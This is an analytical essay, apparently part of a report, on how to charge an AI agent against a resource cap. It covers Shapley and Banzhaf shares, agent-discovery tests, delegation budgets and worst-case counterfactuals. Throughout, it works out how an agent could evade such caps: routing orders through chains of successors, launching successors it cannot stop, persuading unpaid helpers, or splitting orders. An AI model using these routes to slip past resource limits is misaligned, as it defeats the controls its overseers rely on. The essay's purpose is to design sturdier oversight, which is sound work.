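In the worked case, the agent adds 40 units if it joins first, which is the direct count, and 128 if it joins last, which is the charge for its whole policy. The average over all orders of joining is 84. Dividing each batch of units equally among the parties whose acts were needed to obtain it gives the same figure.

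| Units | Parties that must act | Agent | Successor | Contractor | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agent | 40 | | | |
| 50 | Agent, successor | 25 | 25 | | |
| 30 | Agent, contractor | 15 | | 15 | |
| 12 | Recruit | | | | 12 |
| 8 | Agent, recruit | 4 | | | 4 |
| 140 | | 84 | 25 | 15 | 16 |

The shares add up to 140, and the agent's charge of 84 is within its cap. But the other 56 units go to parties that may have no cap. The sum is useful to a regulator only if somebody enforces a limit on every party in the table.

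The rule fixes several faults of the earlier ones. It treats each party as a single player, so removing the agent also removes tomorrow's order, and fourteen planned repeats no longer lower the charge. Two agents that send the contractor the same order are charged 5 each instead of zero, and the contractor is charged the other 20. When eleven companies vote on whether to rent 30 servers, each supporter is charged about 2.7 units after an 11–0 vote and 5 after a 6–5 vote. The charges total 30 in both cases, whereas those based on degree of responsibility totalled 55 and 180.

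### Why this division and not another

The usual argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate and prove it for their setting. The Shapley value is the only method with three properties:

1. *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total.
2. *Symmetry*: two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
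3. *Contribution monotonicity*: a contributor's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and does not fall if those additions rise.

*Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) gives another uniqueness result, which replaces contribution monotonicity with additivity and the null player property. Additivity means that the shares for two separate totals add up to the shares for the combined total. Under the null player property, a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

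These results are only as persuasive as their assumptions. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) cites a theorem about methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, equal treatment of players regardless of name, and a weaker form of monotonicity. Every such method is a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal division of the total. In the worked case, equal division gives every party 35 units, so the agent's charge could be anything from 35 to 84, depending on the mixture. There is good reason for a cap to exclude any mixture that gives weight to equal division, because an agent could then lower its charge by adding bystanders who do nothing.

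Symmetry is harder to defend here because it splits the successor's 50 units equally between the agent and the successor, both of which are necessary, even though the agent wrote or launched the successor. Unequal weights could replace symmetry, but the choice of weights would then determine the charge. Charging the agent in full for everything that needs its participation gives 128 again.

The *Banzhaf index* uses the same formula but gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A contributor's charge is therefore the average amount it adds across all possible groups of the others. The agent's charge in the worked case is still 84, because no batch of units depends on more than two parties. When a batch depends on more than two, the charges may not add up to the total. If three agents must all act to obtain 30 servers, each has a Banzhaf charge of 7.5, for a total of 22.5. If any two of the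 three are enough, each has a charge of 15, for a total of 45. The Shapley charges are 10 each in both cases.

The Banzhaf index does have one advantage, 2-efficiency, which means that two players' charges add up to the charge they would have as a single player. Suppose the agent with the money splits into two programs, both of which must approve the payment, while the other company's agent still supplies the licence. The single agent's Shapley charge was 15 units, but the two programs' Shapley charges total 20, whereas their Banzhaf charges still total 15. An auditor who knows about both programs can therefore add their Banzhaf charges, at least when there are only two, but deciding which programs to add together is harder.

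### Which programs count as one agent

If the agent and the successor are treated as a single player, their 90 units require no other contributor. The merged player's charge is then 90 + 15 + 4 = 109, which is over the cap. If the successor counts as a separate party, the agent's charge is 84, which is within the cap, even though who launched what and the number of servers are the same in both cases.

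The agent can also reduce its share by adding more parties. Suppose it passes the instruction to gather 50 servers through a chain of *m* successors, each of which has to act before the next one can. All *m* + 1 programs are then necessary, so the agent's share of those servers is 50/(*m* + 1). It could reduce its share of its own 40 servers in the same way by buying them through the chain.

| Successors in the chain | Agent's share of the 50 units | Agent's total charge | Total if its own 40 units also go through the chain |
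|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 109 | 109 |
| 1 | 25 | 84 | 64 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 69 | 37 |
| 9 | 5 | 64 | 28 |

With nine successors and all purchases going through them, the charge is 28 units, less than the 40 the agent holds in its own account in the original case. The Banzhaf index makes this worse, since the agent's share of the 50 units becomes 50/2ᵐ, or about 0.1 with nine successors.

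The central objection to using shares as charges is that an agent that can create programs can reduce its own charge by creating players. The formula divides units among players, but somebody has to decide beforehand who the players are. The agent's charge falls when it adds intermediaries that it makes necessary, but not when it adds bystanders, because the null player property gives them a share of zero.

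One reply is that programs are rarely necessary. If the successor failed to start, the agent might launch another. The successor then adds nothing the agent couldn't obtain without it, so the agent is charged for all 50 units and the total is 109. A backup plan lowers the charge under the per-act counterfactual rule but raises it here. Similarly, if either of two contractors would fill the order, the agent's charge for the 30 servers rises from 15 to 20, and with many contractors it approaches 30. But this reply depends on what the agent would do after a failure, so an agent that commits itself to never relaunching a failed successor keeps the lower charge.

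A more direct reply is to group the players by who controls them. The *Owen value* first divides the total among groups, then divides each group's part among its members. If the agent and the successor form one group, and the contractor and the recruit are each in a group of their own, the first group's part is 109, and it stays at 109 if more successors are added. Within that group, the agent's share is still 84 and the successor's is 25. The cap therefore has to apply to the group's part, since grouping makes no difference if only the agent's own share is compared with the cap.

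Grouping also requires a test of control. A successor that takes orders from the agent throughout the week clearly belongs in the group. One that receives its goal at launch and then acts alone is no longer under the agent's control in the ordinary sense, and leaving it out of the group brings the charge back to 84. An agent minimizing its charge would therefore launch successors that it couldn't direct or stop, the kind safety engineers should want least.

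### A causal test for agents

One could try to detect agents by experiment instead of asking who controls a program. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if changing the consequences of its actions would change its policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

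Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter changes that probability to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn of the change, it will start choosing left. To represent this, they pair every variable in the causal model with a second one, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing, and this rule depends on the mechanism that places the cheese.

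The mouse's rule also depends on how slippery the ice is, but the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects the chance of getting cheese. Two tests identify what an agent values for its own sake:

1. The experimenter cuts off all further effects of a variable. If the agent still responds to changes in how that variable comes about, the variable is a candidate.
2. The experimenter cuts off all effects of the agent's decision. If the response then disappears, the decision was responding for the sake of its consequences.

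The cheese passes both tests, but the mouse's position fails the first. An algorithm then draws links between decisions and the variables they are meant to influence, and treats everything these links connect as one agent.

In simple cases, the algorithm gives a clear answer for the successor. Suppose that if servers had been useless for the agent's project, the agent would not have launched the successor and the successor would not have rented servers. Both decisions then link to the same variable, the project's success, so the algorithm finds one agent and the charge is 109. If the successor instead pursues a score of its own, which the agent doesn't value for its own sake, the algorithm finds two agents and the charge is 84. The agent can get this lower charge by programming the successor to maximise a score that happens to rise with every server it rents.

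The test can also merge separate agents into one. If the recruit comes to care about the project for its own sake, his decisions link to the same variable as the agent's and the successor's. All three then count as one agent with a charge of 125, unless the model has separate variables for what each of them values. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The choice of variables therefore affects the charge here too, as it did for actual causation. One of the assumptions is that unconnected decisions belong to different agents, since no experiment could show otherwise. A single program that ran two unrelated projects would then count as two agents, and its developer could claim two caps.

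Kenton and colleagues stress that whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat attached to it would carry on as before. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known, so the thermostat and its creation process together count as an agent. The same holds for a program that stops learning after training. Likewise, a successor that follows a fixed script is an agent only when combined with the agent that wrote the script, which supports a charge of 109. A successor that keeps replanning counts as an agent by itself, so there is a stronger case for treating it as a separate player. The charge for launching a program is therefore lower when the program is more capable and independent.

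Another definition can classify the script differently. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) bases its definition on whether a machine can be consistently interpreted as solving a decision problem with incomplete information, regardless of how the machine came to exist. If the script can be interpreted this way, it is a player in its own right, and the agent's charge is 84 again. Facts about the servers don't help in choosing between the two definitions.

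Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct agents if, among other things, each agent chooses optimally in every situation and the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. These conditions are hard to meet for a contractor or a program that doesn't exist yet, though they are easier to approach in software simulations. Tom Everitt, a co-author, commented under a forum post by zac_kenton that the work's main value is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". Conceptual clarification is a reasonable aim for research, but a verifier needs a yes or no about each program.

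It seems safer to settle this in the specification, which could say that an agent and every program it launches, directly or through other programs, are one player. The charge in the worked case is then 109, and the agent can't lower it by launching a chain of successors. It can still lower the charge through a chain of people. If the agent pays a contractor who must hire another, and so on through four contractors, the merged player's share of the 30 servers falls from 15 to 6. Its total charge is then 90 + 6 + 4 = 100, which complies with the cap.

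### What other divisions reward

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) examine what happens when agents know that a division method will be used to judge them. They measure a team's inefficiency as the best return it could have achieved minus the return it did achieve, and divide that shortfall as blame. A group's *marginal inefficiency* is how much its members could have improved the return by changing their policies while everyone else's stayed the same. If using fewer servers counts as better performance in the worked case, the agent's marginal inefficiency is 128.

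The Shapley value lacks two desirable properties. One is *rationality*, which requires that no group receive more blame than its own marginal inefficiency. The Shapley value violates this when two agents send the contractor the same order, because it gives each a share of 5 although neither could have prevented the rental alone. For a cap, this failure seems to be an advantage, since a rule that satisfied rationality would charge both agents nothing.

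The failure of *performance monotonicity* is more serious. This property requires that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that gives the team an equal or better result while the others' policies stay fixed. Suppose an agent rents 12 servers itself and is charged 12. If it instead sends an order through two programs that must both pass it on, and obtains 30 servers, its Shapley charge is 10. The total is 18 servers higher, yet the agent has used less of its cap. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for those who contribute nothing. A designer who wants to remove the incentive to route orders through other programs therefore has to give up one of the other three properties.

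Their study compares the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index with three alternatives:

- *Marginal contribution* gives each agent its own marginal inefficiency, which is how the counterfactual rule arrives at 128.
- *Max-efficient rationality* distributes as much blame as it can without violating rationality.
- *Average participation*, the researchers' own proposal, takes every possible group, divides its marginal inefficiency equally among the members who matter to the outcome, and averages the results over all groups.

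They tested these methods in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents steer the same piece across a grid in which some cells carry a penalty and others a larger one. The second agent can override the first, also for a penalty, and it plans its overrides using a model of how the first behaves. It acts best when that model is correct, so a method that rewards good performance should assign it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. Under those two, an agent could reduce its blame by planning with an incorrect model of its partner.

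In the second environment, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step, the team gains a point if at least *m* of them take the lower path and loses a point otherwise. All four always take the upper path, so the team loses a point every time. Working through the formulas gives the following totals, as percentages of the team's inefficiency. They are consistent with the violations that Triantafyllou and colleagues report.

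| Agents needed on the lower path | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Average participation | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The marginal contribution column shows both faults of the counterfactual rule. When one agent could have saved the team, each of the four gets the full blame, which is double counting. When saving the team would have taken two or more agents, changing one agent's behaviour makes no difference, so no agent gets any blame.

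Applied to the worked case, the same five methods give the agent very different charges.

| Method | Agent's charge | Sum of all four charges |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 128 | 228 |
| Shapley value | 84 | 140 |
| Banzhaf index | 84 | 140 |
| Average participation | 33 | 98 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Anything from 40 to 128 | 140 |

Average participation handles incentives better, but it charges the agent less than the 40 units in its own account, which would be unacceptable for any cap. Max-efficient rationality has many solutions here and needs a separate rule to choose one. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Of these five methods, marginal contribution seems the best basis for a cap on one agent, despite the double counting, because adding intermediaries doesn't lower the charge. A cap based on it would still need the Shapley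 value, or a similar method, for rentals that several agents would each have caused alone.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider an investigator who knows the agents' policies only approximately. They want such an investigator never to blame an agent more than full knowledge would justify, a property they call *Blackstone consistency*. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate of the policies typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as the estimate got worse. Taking the lowest blame compatible with the evidence removed the over-blaming but left more of the inefficiency unassigned. For enforcing a cap, the highest charge compatible with the evidence is usually the better choice, because a missed breach is worse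 than wasted allowance.

### Dividing the effect of a single act

The Shapley value can also be used to divide the effect of one act among the routes by which it reached the outcome. In their work on decomposing counterfactual effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues do this in two stages. They first separate the effect that passes through agents' later decisions from the effect that passes through the environment, and then divide the agents' part among the individual agents.

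The two routes can depend on each other, which complicates the first stage. Suppose the agent's bulk purchase causes a data centre's software to open 20 more places, and also prompts a customer to order 20 servers. The customer gets the servers only if both happen. Blocking either effect while keeping the other therefore removes 20 servers. Adding the two results gives 40, although the purchase led to only 20 servers.

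Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the second effect from the other end. They set the agents' later decisions to what they would have been under the alternative action, and ask what difference the environment still makes. In this example it makes none, because without an order the extra places stay empty. In general,

total effect = effect through all agents − reverse effect through the environment

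The two parts now always add up to the total. The drawback is that anything needing both routes, like the 20 servers here, is charged entirely to the agents.

In the failed sepsis treatment that Triantafyllou and colleagues analyse, the agents accounted for a little under half of the total effect. The second stage applies the Shapley value to agent-specific effects, which measure how much of an act's effect passes through a chosen group of agents. This divides the agents' part between the clinician and the AI system, and the AI system receives more. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

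They tested the second stage on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. Unlike the separate agent-specific effects, the two shares always added up to the agents' part. The clinician's share still fell to zero as his trust in the AI became complete.

A second experiment is more worrying for a resource meter. A language model, the planner, tells two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner detected this and told the robot to deliver the object to the green location. The Shapley division gave this robot all of the agents' part and the planner nothing, because the planner can't affect the grid directly and its instruction adds nothing once the analysis has fixed what the robot does.

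When applied to the launch of the successor, the same division attributes all 50 units to the successor. This correctly identifies who carried out the acquisition, but using it as the charge would exempt any agent that works by giving instructions. The method also divides the environment's part among successive states of the world, according to how much uncertainty about the effect each would remove. In most of the 437 cases examined, a few states accounted for nearly all of the environment's part. An auditor could use this to find the few moments in a market that need close modelling, which seems a better use of the method than setting the charge.

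### Agents that know the allocation rule

Every method of this kind must specify what the parties outside a group do. In the worked case, they are idle. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume instead that these parties act to make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible.

In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 had it braked, and the second with probability 0.6. If only the first car is committed to not braking, the second brakes, and the chance of a crash is 0.6. If only the second is committed, the chance is 0.2. If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The Shapley shares are

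first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They add up to 0.88 because a risk of 0.12 was unavoidable. The first car has more responsibility because it was better able to stop.

In the worked case, each party keeps the count lowest by doing nothing, so this assumption also gives 84. The result changes if the agent could have talked the recruit out of his private plan. Under this assumption, an agent outside the group would do so, and all 20 of the recruit's units would therefore depend on both of them. The agent's share of those units rises from 4 to 10, and its charge rises to 90.

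One can also treat the breach as the outcome, as Mu and Najib treat the crash. The total exceeds 100 only if the agent, the successor, and at least one of the contractor and the recruit act. The agent and the successor then each bear 5/12 of the responsibility, and the contractor and the recruit each bear 1/12.

Mu and Najib then ask how agents will behave if they know about the allocation. Each agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. With λ = 10 and invented payoffs, they calculate that the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. These numbers do little more than illustrate the method, and the formula behind them gives a crash probability of zero when neither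 car brakes, which contradicts the earlier example.

A penalty of this kind is weaker than a cap, because a large enough payoff outweighs it. It also rewards the agent for adding intermediaries. If the agent inserts a second successor that must act before the first can, its responsibility for the breach falls from 5/12, about 0.42, to 0.30. With λ = 10, the penalty falls from about 4.2 to 3, although the breach is as certain as before.

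Limiting responsibility instead of penalizing it does not solve this. Mu and Najib extend a logic for automatic verification so that a specification can require an agent's responsibility for an outcome to stay below a chosen bound. With a bound of 0.35, a verifier would reject the plan with one successor and approve the plan with two.

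## Limiting resources without deciding who caused what

Adding successors can get a plan past a limit on responsibility, so one might instead limit quantities that an auditor can add up, without measuring responsibility. Engineers already do this with the computing power that agents use.

### Budgets passed down a chain of delegation

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a team that ran four AI agents on a research job. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop asking for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), which software outside the agent enforces. The last column below shows such a contract for the successor in the worked case.

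| Part | What it fixes | Example for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the agent receives | A description of the job |
| *O*, output | What it must deliver, and the lowest acceptable quality | A finished analysis |
| *S*, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Data analysis and server rental |
| *R*, resources | A budget for each resource | 50 servers |
| *T*, time | When the contract starts and how long it lasts | One week from Monday |
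| *Φ*, success criteria | Weighted conditions that must reach a threshold | The client accepts the analysis |
| *Ψ*, termination | Events that end the contract whether or not the job is done | Any budget runs out |

While the contract runs, the agent's consumption *c* of each resource *i* must stay within that resource's budget *b*, so cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ at every time *t*. Exceeding any one budget ends the contract, even if the agent has plenty left of everything else.

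An agent with a contract can issue subcontracts to others, who can issue their own. Ye and Tan require total consumption to obey a conservation law for each resource:

sum of consumption over all agents ≤ budget of the whole system

To keep to the limit, a parent's own consumption plus the budgets it gives its children can't exceed its own budget. If the agent has 100 servers to allocate and uses 40 itself, it can grant at most 60. If it grants the successor 50, the successor can grant its helpers at most 50 between them. Each grant comes out of an amount that the level above has already counted, so the total stays within 100 however long the chain becomes. Putting nine successors in a row, which reduced the agent's Shapley charge to 28, doesn't change this limit.

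Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments with two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. They measured consumption mainly in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | One agent writes code and another tests it, on 70 problems, each run with and without a contract | 3,461 tokens on average with a contract, 34,606 without |
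| Research pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a reporter share a budget of 100,000 tokens, on 50 topics | No violation of the conservation law |
| Strategy modes | 50 logic puzzles under three contracts that allow no, low or medium reasoning effort | 70, 76 and 86 per cent solved |
| Crisis communication | 24 urgent messages, with or without a quality threshold and a limit on revisions | 23 per cent fewer tokens with a contract, at similar quality |

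The 90 per cent saving in the code experiment is weaker evidence for budgets than it looks. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without a contract had six rounds and no token limit. Token use in the contracted runs had a variance of 10.1 million, or a standard deviation of about 3,200. With that spread over 70 runs, no run can have used even 30,000 tokens, so the token budget never stopped a run. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds and from prompts that showed the agents their remaining budget. Agents with contracts also solved fewer problems, 52.9 per cent against 60.0, though a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.13).

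The research pipeline is closer to a resource cap. Its orchestrating software checks the conservation law when it allocates the budgets, so a correct program will always report zero violations. One agent nevertheless used 56,000 tokens, 16,000 over its allowance, before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan explain that the token count is available only after a model call ends, so a monitor can block the next call but not shorten the current one. Servers are easier to cap because the size of a rental order is known before anyone fills it.

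Ye and Tan's agents are all programs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, include AI agents that delegate to people. They want every delegated task's specification to state resource limits, and they treat a delegate's overspending as a reason to intervene and perhaps reassign the task. They would exempt short, routine tasks of low importance from these procedures, since the effort of negotiating and checking can outweigh the task's value. The exemption is reasonable for efficiency, but under a cap it would give an agent a reason to split an order for 30 servers into 30 orders for one server each.

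### From spending to acquiring

These budgets limit what a party spends out of a grant, whereas a resource cap limits what it acquires. Suppose the successor has a budget of $50 and earns $5,000 by selling its services. A monitor that sees every payment will stop it from spending more than $50, but the contract does not limit how much it can earn and keep. It can also borrow servers for free without using any of the budget.

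One could extend the ledger to acquisitions, although neither paper proposes this. Everyone who accepts a contract from the agent, directly or through others, would record in the ledger what they acquire under it, and these entries would count against the agent's cap. In the worked case, the total counted against the cap is 40 + 50 + 30 = 120. The recruit's 20 units are not counted because persuading somebody creates no contract.

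Such a ledger avoids several of the earlier difficulties because nobody has to work out what would have happened without the agent. The contractor's 30 units count whether or not the agent would have placed the same order the next day, so an agent gains nothing by planning fallbacks. If two agents order the same servers on the same morning, the invoices show who paid.

Somebody still has to decide which acquisitions fall under a contract. Payment is a convention for deciding this, and it usually, but not always, matches causation. If the contractor rents 30 servers for the agent and 200 for other customers, the invoices show which are the agent's. But if he spends his profit from the agent's order on five more servers for himself, he has those five because of the agent, even though they don't appear in the ledger for the agent's order.

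The ledger can also be used to block orders before they are placed. After the agent has bought 40 servers and granted the successor 50, it has ten left in its 100-server allowance and can't order 30. It could order ten, but the recruit's 20 servers, which the ledger doesn't count, would bring the real total to 120. The serious weakness is that an agent short of allowance could persuade people to help it instead of paying them. If volunteers rented 500 servers for it, the ledger would still show 100.

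Lowering the cap to 80 would leave room for this recruit's 20 units, but not if the recruit had 500. A lower cap can compensate for an omission only if someone knows how large the omission could be.

A ban on delegation has the same gap. With Ye and Tan's contracts, a designer can easily write part of the ban by leaving launching programs and making payments out of the agent's skills. But the agent can persuade others just by writing messages, which it may need to do for almost any job. The ban would also rule out specialised helpers that the ledger can allow, and it depends as much as the ledger does on detecting a secretly launched successor. A ledger therefore seems better than a general ban.

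The specification could fill the gap more directly with a narrower ban, which would forbid the agent to ask anyone to acquire resources for it without pay. A verifier would have to recognise such requests, which is hard when an agent only hints, but wouldn't have to work out what the listener would have done otherwise. If an agent tried to evade the ban by paying each volunteer a dollar, the volunteers would become contractors and the ledger would include their servers.

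### Counting everyone the agent could have influenced

Another way to include the recruit is to cap the total resources held by everyone the agent could have influenced. In the worked case, that includes all four parties, so the charge is 140. The rule doesn't depend on payment, control or intention, and it doesn't require estimating the recruit's private plan.

A theorem in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) helps show what such a cap guarantees. In a causal graph, arrows lead into each variable from the variables that its equation uses. A variable X is an *ancestor* of Y if a chain of arrows leads from X to Y. Beckers proves that if Y depends on X, even if only while some third variable is held at a chosen value, then X must be an ancestor of Y.

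If the graph is correct and the cap covers every holder downstream of the agent's possible acts, the cap counts every holding that depends on the agent. That includes holdings that depend on the agent only under a contingency, such as the contractor's when there is a backup order. An auditor only has to check which arrows exist, which is much less work than checking the equations.

The converse of the theorem is false, so the cap can count holdings that don't depend on the agent at all. In Beckers's counterexample, *Z* determines whether *X* equals *A* or −*A*, and *Y* is the absolute value of *X*. *Z* is an ancestor of *Y*, but changing *Z* never changes *Y*. The same thing happens with the customer who asks the agent which of two equally good suppliers to use. The advice determines where his 30 servers are but not how many he has, yet the cap counts all 30 against the agent.

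Ordinary activities produce much larger errors:

- *Trade.* The agent buys its 40 servers from a dealer who has 5,000 in stock. The purchase affects the dealer, so his stock counts and the agent's first order breaches the cap.
- *Teaching.* A student who owns 200 servers takes a lesson from the agent, and all 200 count.
- *Publishing.* The agent posts a guide to server maintenance. If 10,000 readers have one server each, the charge rises by 10,000.

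The cap covers everyone the agent *could* have influenced, so the agent can't reduce the number of people covered by staying silent. Whether it writes to someone is a variable in the graph even if it doesn't write, and silence can affect what people hold. For example, an agent might fail to warn a customer that his lease is about to end. An agent with an email account could influence nearly everyone who has an address, so the rule becomes the cap on the world's total holdings and has the same interference problem.

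Subtracting what each party held at the start of the period would remove some of these errors, because the dealer's remaining stock and the student's 200 servers would no longer count. The charge in the worked case would still be 140 if the four parties started with nothing. But a student who rented ten more servers for his own reasons would still use up ten units of the agent's allowance.

A total cap makes more sense in a closed setting. Suppose the agent can reach only ten accounts in one data centre, and the centre's software limits those accounts to 100 servers in total. No plan can then exceed the cap through those accounts, regardless of who persuades whom. Dalrymple and colleagues call safety conditions of this type "conservative", meaning that they are intended to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. One of their examples is a requirement that an AI system have no incentive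 to influence any part of the outside world.

In the data centre, most of the protection comes from the closed list of accounts. Outside the data centre, a total cap would in effect ban most trade and conversation, and a list of approved contacts would do this more clearly. Changing the size of the cap doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller cap would block more harmless contact, and one large enough to permit the maintenance guide would also let the agent gather 10,000 servers for itself.

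### Charging the worst case

A developer who wants to keep the counterfactual charge can instead use a world model that leaves human behaviour uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against every one. They call this nondeterminism, which differs from probability because the model assigns no likelihoods to the behaviours.

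Suppose nobody knows the recruit's private plan, and the model says only that, left alone, he might have gathered anything from 0 to 15 units. Call that number *u*. Removing the agent's whole policy then gives

charge = 140 − u, with u between 0 and 15

so the charge lies between 125 and 140. The original figure of 12 units gives 128. A verifier that has to check every value of *u* must use 140. If the cap were 130, the agent would comply for any *u* of at least 10, but the verifier would still reject the plan.

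*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) defines counterfactuals for models in which an equation can give several possible values instead of one. An outcome *would* have happened if it occurs in every solution of the altered equations, and *might* have happened if it occurs in at least one. In Beckers's example, a patient receives no treatment and dies. With treatment, she might or might not have recovered. A standard deterministic model would have to include a hidden fact that determines which.

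The same distinction applies to the recruit's 20 units. Without the agent, he could have gathered at most 15, so he *would* have lacked the last five and *might* have lacked any of the others. The lower total of 125 therefore counts only the units that would not have existed without the agent, while the higher total of 140 also counts those that might not have. In his later work on actual causation, Beckers defines counterfactual dependence by the weaker condition that the outcome might have been different. A specification that adopted his definition would charge 140, as the cautious verifier does.

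Beckers also has a rule that stops uncertainty about one person from spreading to others. If nothing that influences a variable changes, the variable keeps its actual value. Suppose the model allows the contractor to rent anything from 20 to 35 servers when he receives an order, and he actually rented 30. If we remove only the message to the recruit, the contractor still has his order, so he still rents 30. Without this rule, he might have rented 20, and ten of his servers would seem to be due to the message to the recruit.

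As Beckers describes it, a rival definition by Fausto Barbero holds fixed only the variables that aren't downstream of the intervention. This definition would be a bad basis for a cap. Suppose the agent never contacts the recruit, who rents 12 servers on his own. To calculate the charge, the verifier sets the agent's action to silence, which it already was. The recruit's choice is downstream of that intervention, so under Barbero's definition he might have rented nothing, and the agent could be charged 12 units even though it never contacted him. Beckers's rule gives zero. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that his counterfactuals may be closer to those of the philosopher David Lewis, because they consider worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the supposition true.

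How the modeller describes a person can matter more than how wide the ranges are. Suppose the recruit is either an enthusiast, who rents 12 servers alone and 20 if persuaded, or a sceptic, who rents none alone and 5 if persuaded. The agent adds 8 servers in one case and 5 in the other, so the worst case is 8. If the modeller records only that the recruit rents 0 to 12 alone and 5 to 20 if persuaded, the connection between the two ranges is lost and the worst case becomes 20 − 0 = 20. Dalrymple and colleagues ask the verifier to check each behaviour as a whole, which preserves the connection. In Beckers's models, the modeller would have to add a variable for which kind of person the recruit is.

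### Whether probabilities can narrow the range

Adding probabilities doesn't always reduce the range to a single number, because they can leave a counterfactual open. This happens with the contractor who has an even chance of renting 30 servers whether or not the agent orders them. Pearl's standard method adds a hidden variable for what the contractor would do with and without an order, but the known probabilities don't determine that variable's distribution. If the agent ordered the servers and the contractor rented them, the expected charge could be anything from 0 to 30 servers.

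In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) gets a single answer by assuming that what the contractor does with an order is independent of what he would do without one. The probability that the contractor would have rented anyway is then one-half, so the expected charge is 15. Beckers justifies the independence by requiring the model to be *causally complete*, meaning that it includes every cause of its variables, so no omitted cause could connect the two outcomes.

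This condition is very hard to meet for people. Even a contractor who decides by tossing a coin follows a definite rule. If the model omits his rule, it isn't causally complete, and the figure of 15 has no justification. Beckers accepts that his method is useful only where we can in effect establish completeness, and gives computer programs and manufacturing processes as examples. The method therefore suits the successor much better than the recruit.

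The recruit's charge may not even have an exact value that better information would reveal. Beckers reports the statistician Philip Dawid's view that counterfactuals are meaningless when no real property of the world settles them. Beckers rejects that conclusion but agrees that such properties are often missing. He argues that they can be missing even in a deterministic world if the model describes it coarsely, and that many everyday concepts, such as "being grateful", have no settled translation into finer facts. "Being persuaded" is presumably another such concept. If Dawid is right, charging 140 is a convention for dealing with people, not a cautious estimate of an unknown number. That would make the ledger's reliance on payment seem less arbitrary.

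### What a cautious charge costs

Worst-case charging proves that the agent's charge can't exceed the cap, provided that the model's set includes every person's real behaviour and the plan passes for every behaviour in the set. A wider set is more likely to include people's real behaviour, but it can quickly raise the worst-case charge. If ten recruits each hold 20 units and would each have gathered 0 to 15 alone, the agent's charge for them is between 50 and 200. If they would have gathered an average of 7.5 units each, the expected charge would be 125, but a verifier without probabilities has to use 200, which assumes that all ten would have gathered nothing.

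This approach is even more restrictive before the agent acts, because the verifier must also assume the largest possible response to a message. With 90 units already counted for the agent and the successor, it would refuse any message that might lead somebody to rent more than ten servers, which most people with a credit card could do. Unless the model includes a plausible upper limit on each person's response, the verifier will block nearly every conversation.

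When the lowest possible value of *u* is zero, the cautious charge is the recruit's full holding. The verifier could get the same 140 by adding up what the four parties hold, without any counterfactual model. The model is useful only when there is evidence that the minimum is above zero. If the recruit had signed a binding lease for 12 servers before the agent contacted him, *u* would be between 12 and 15, and the cautious charge would fall to 128.

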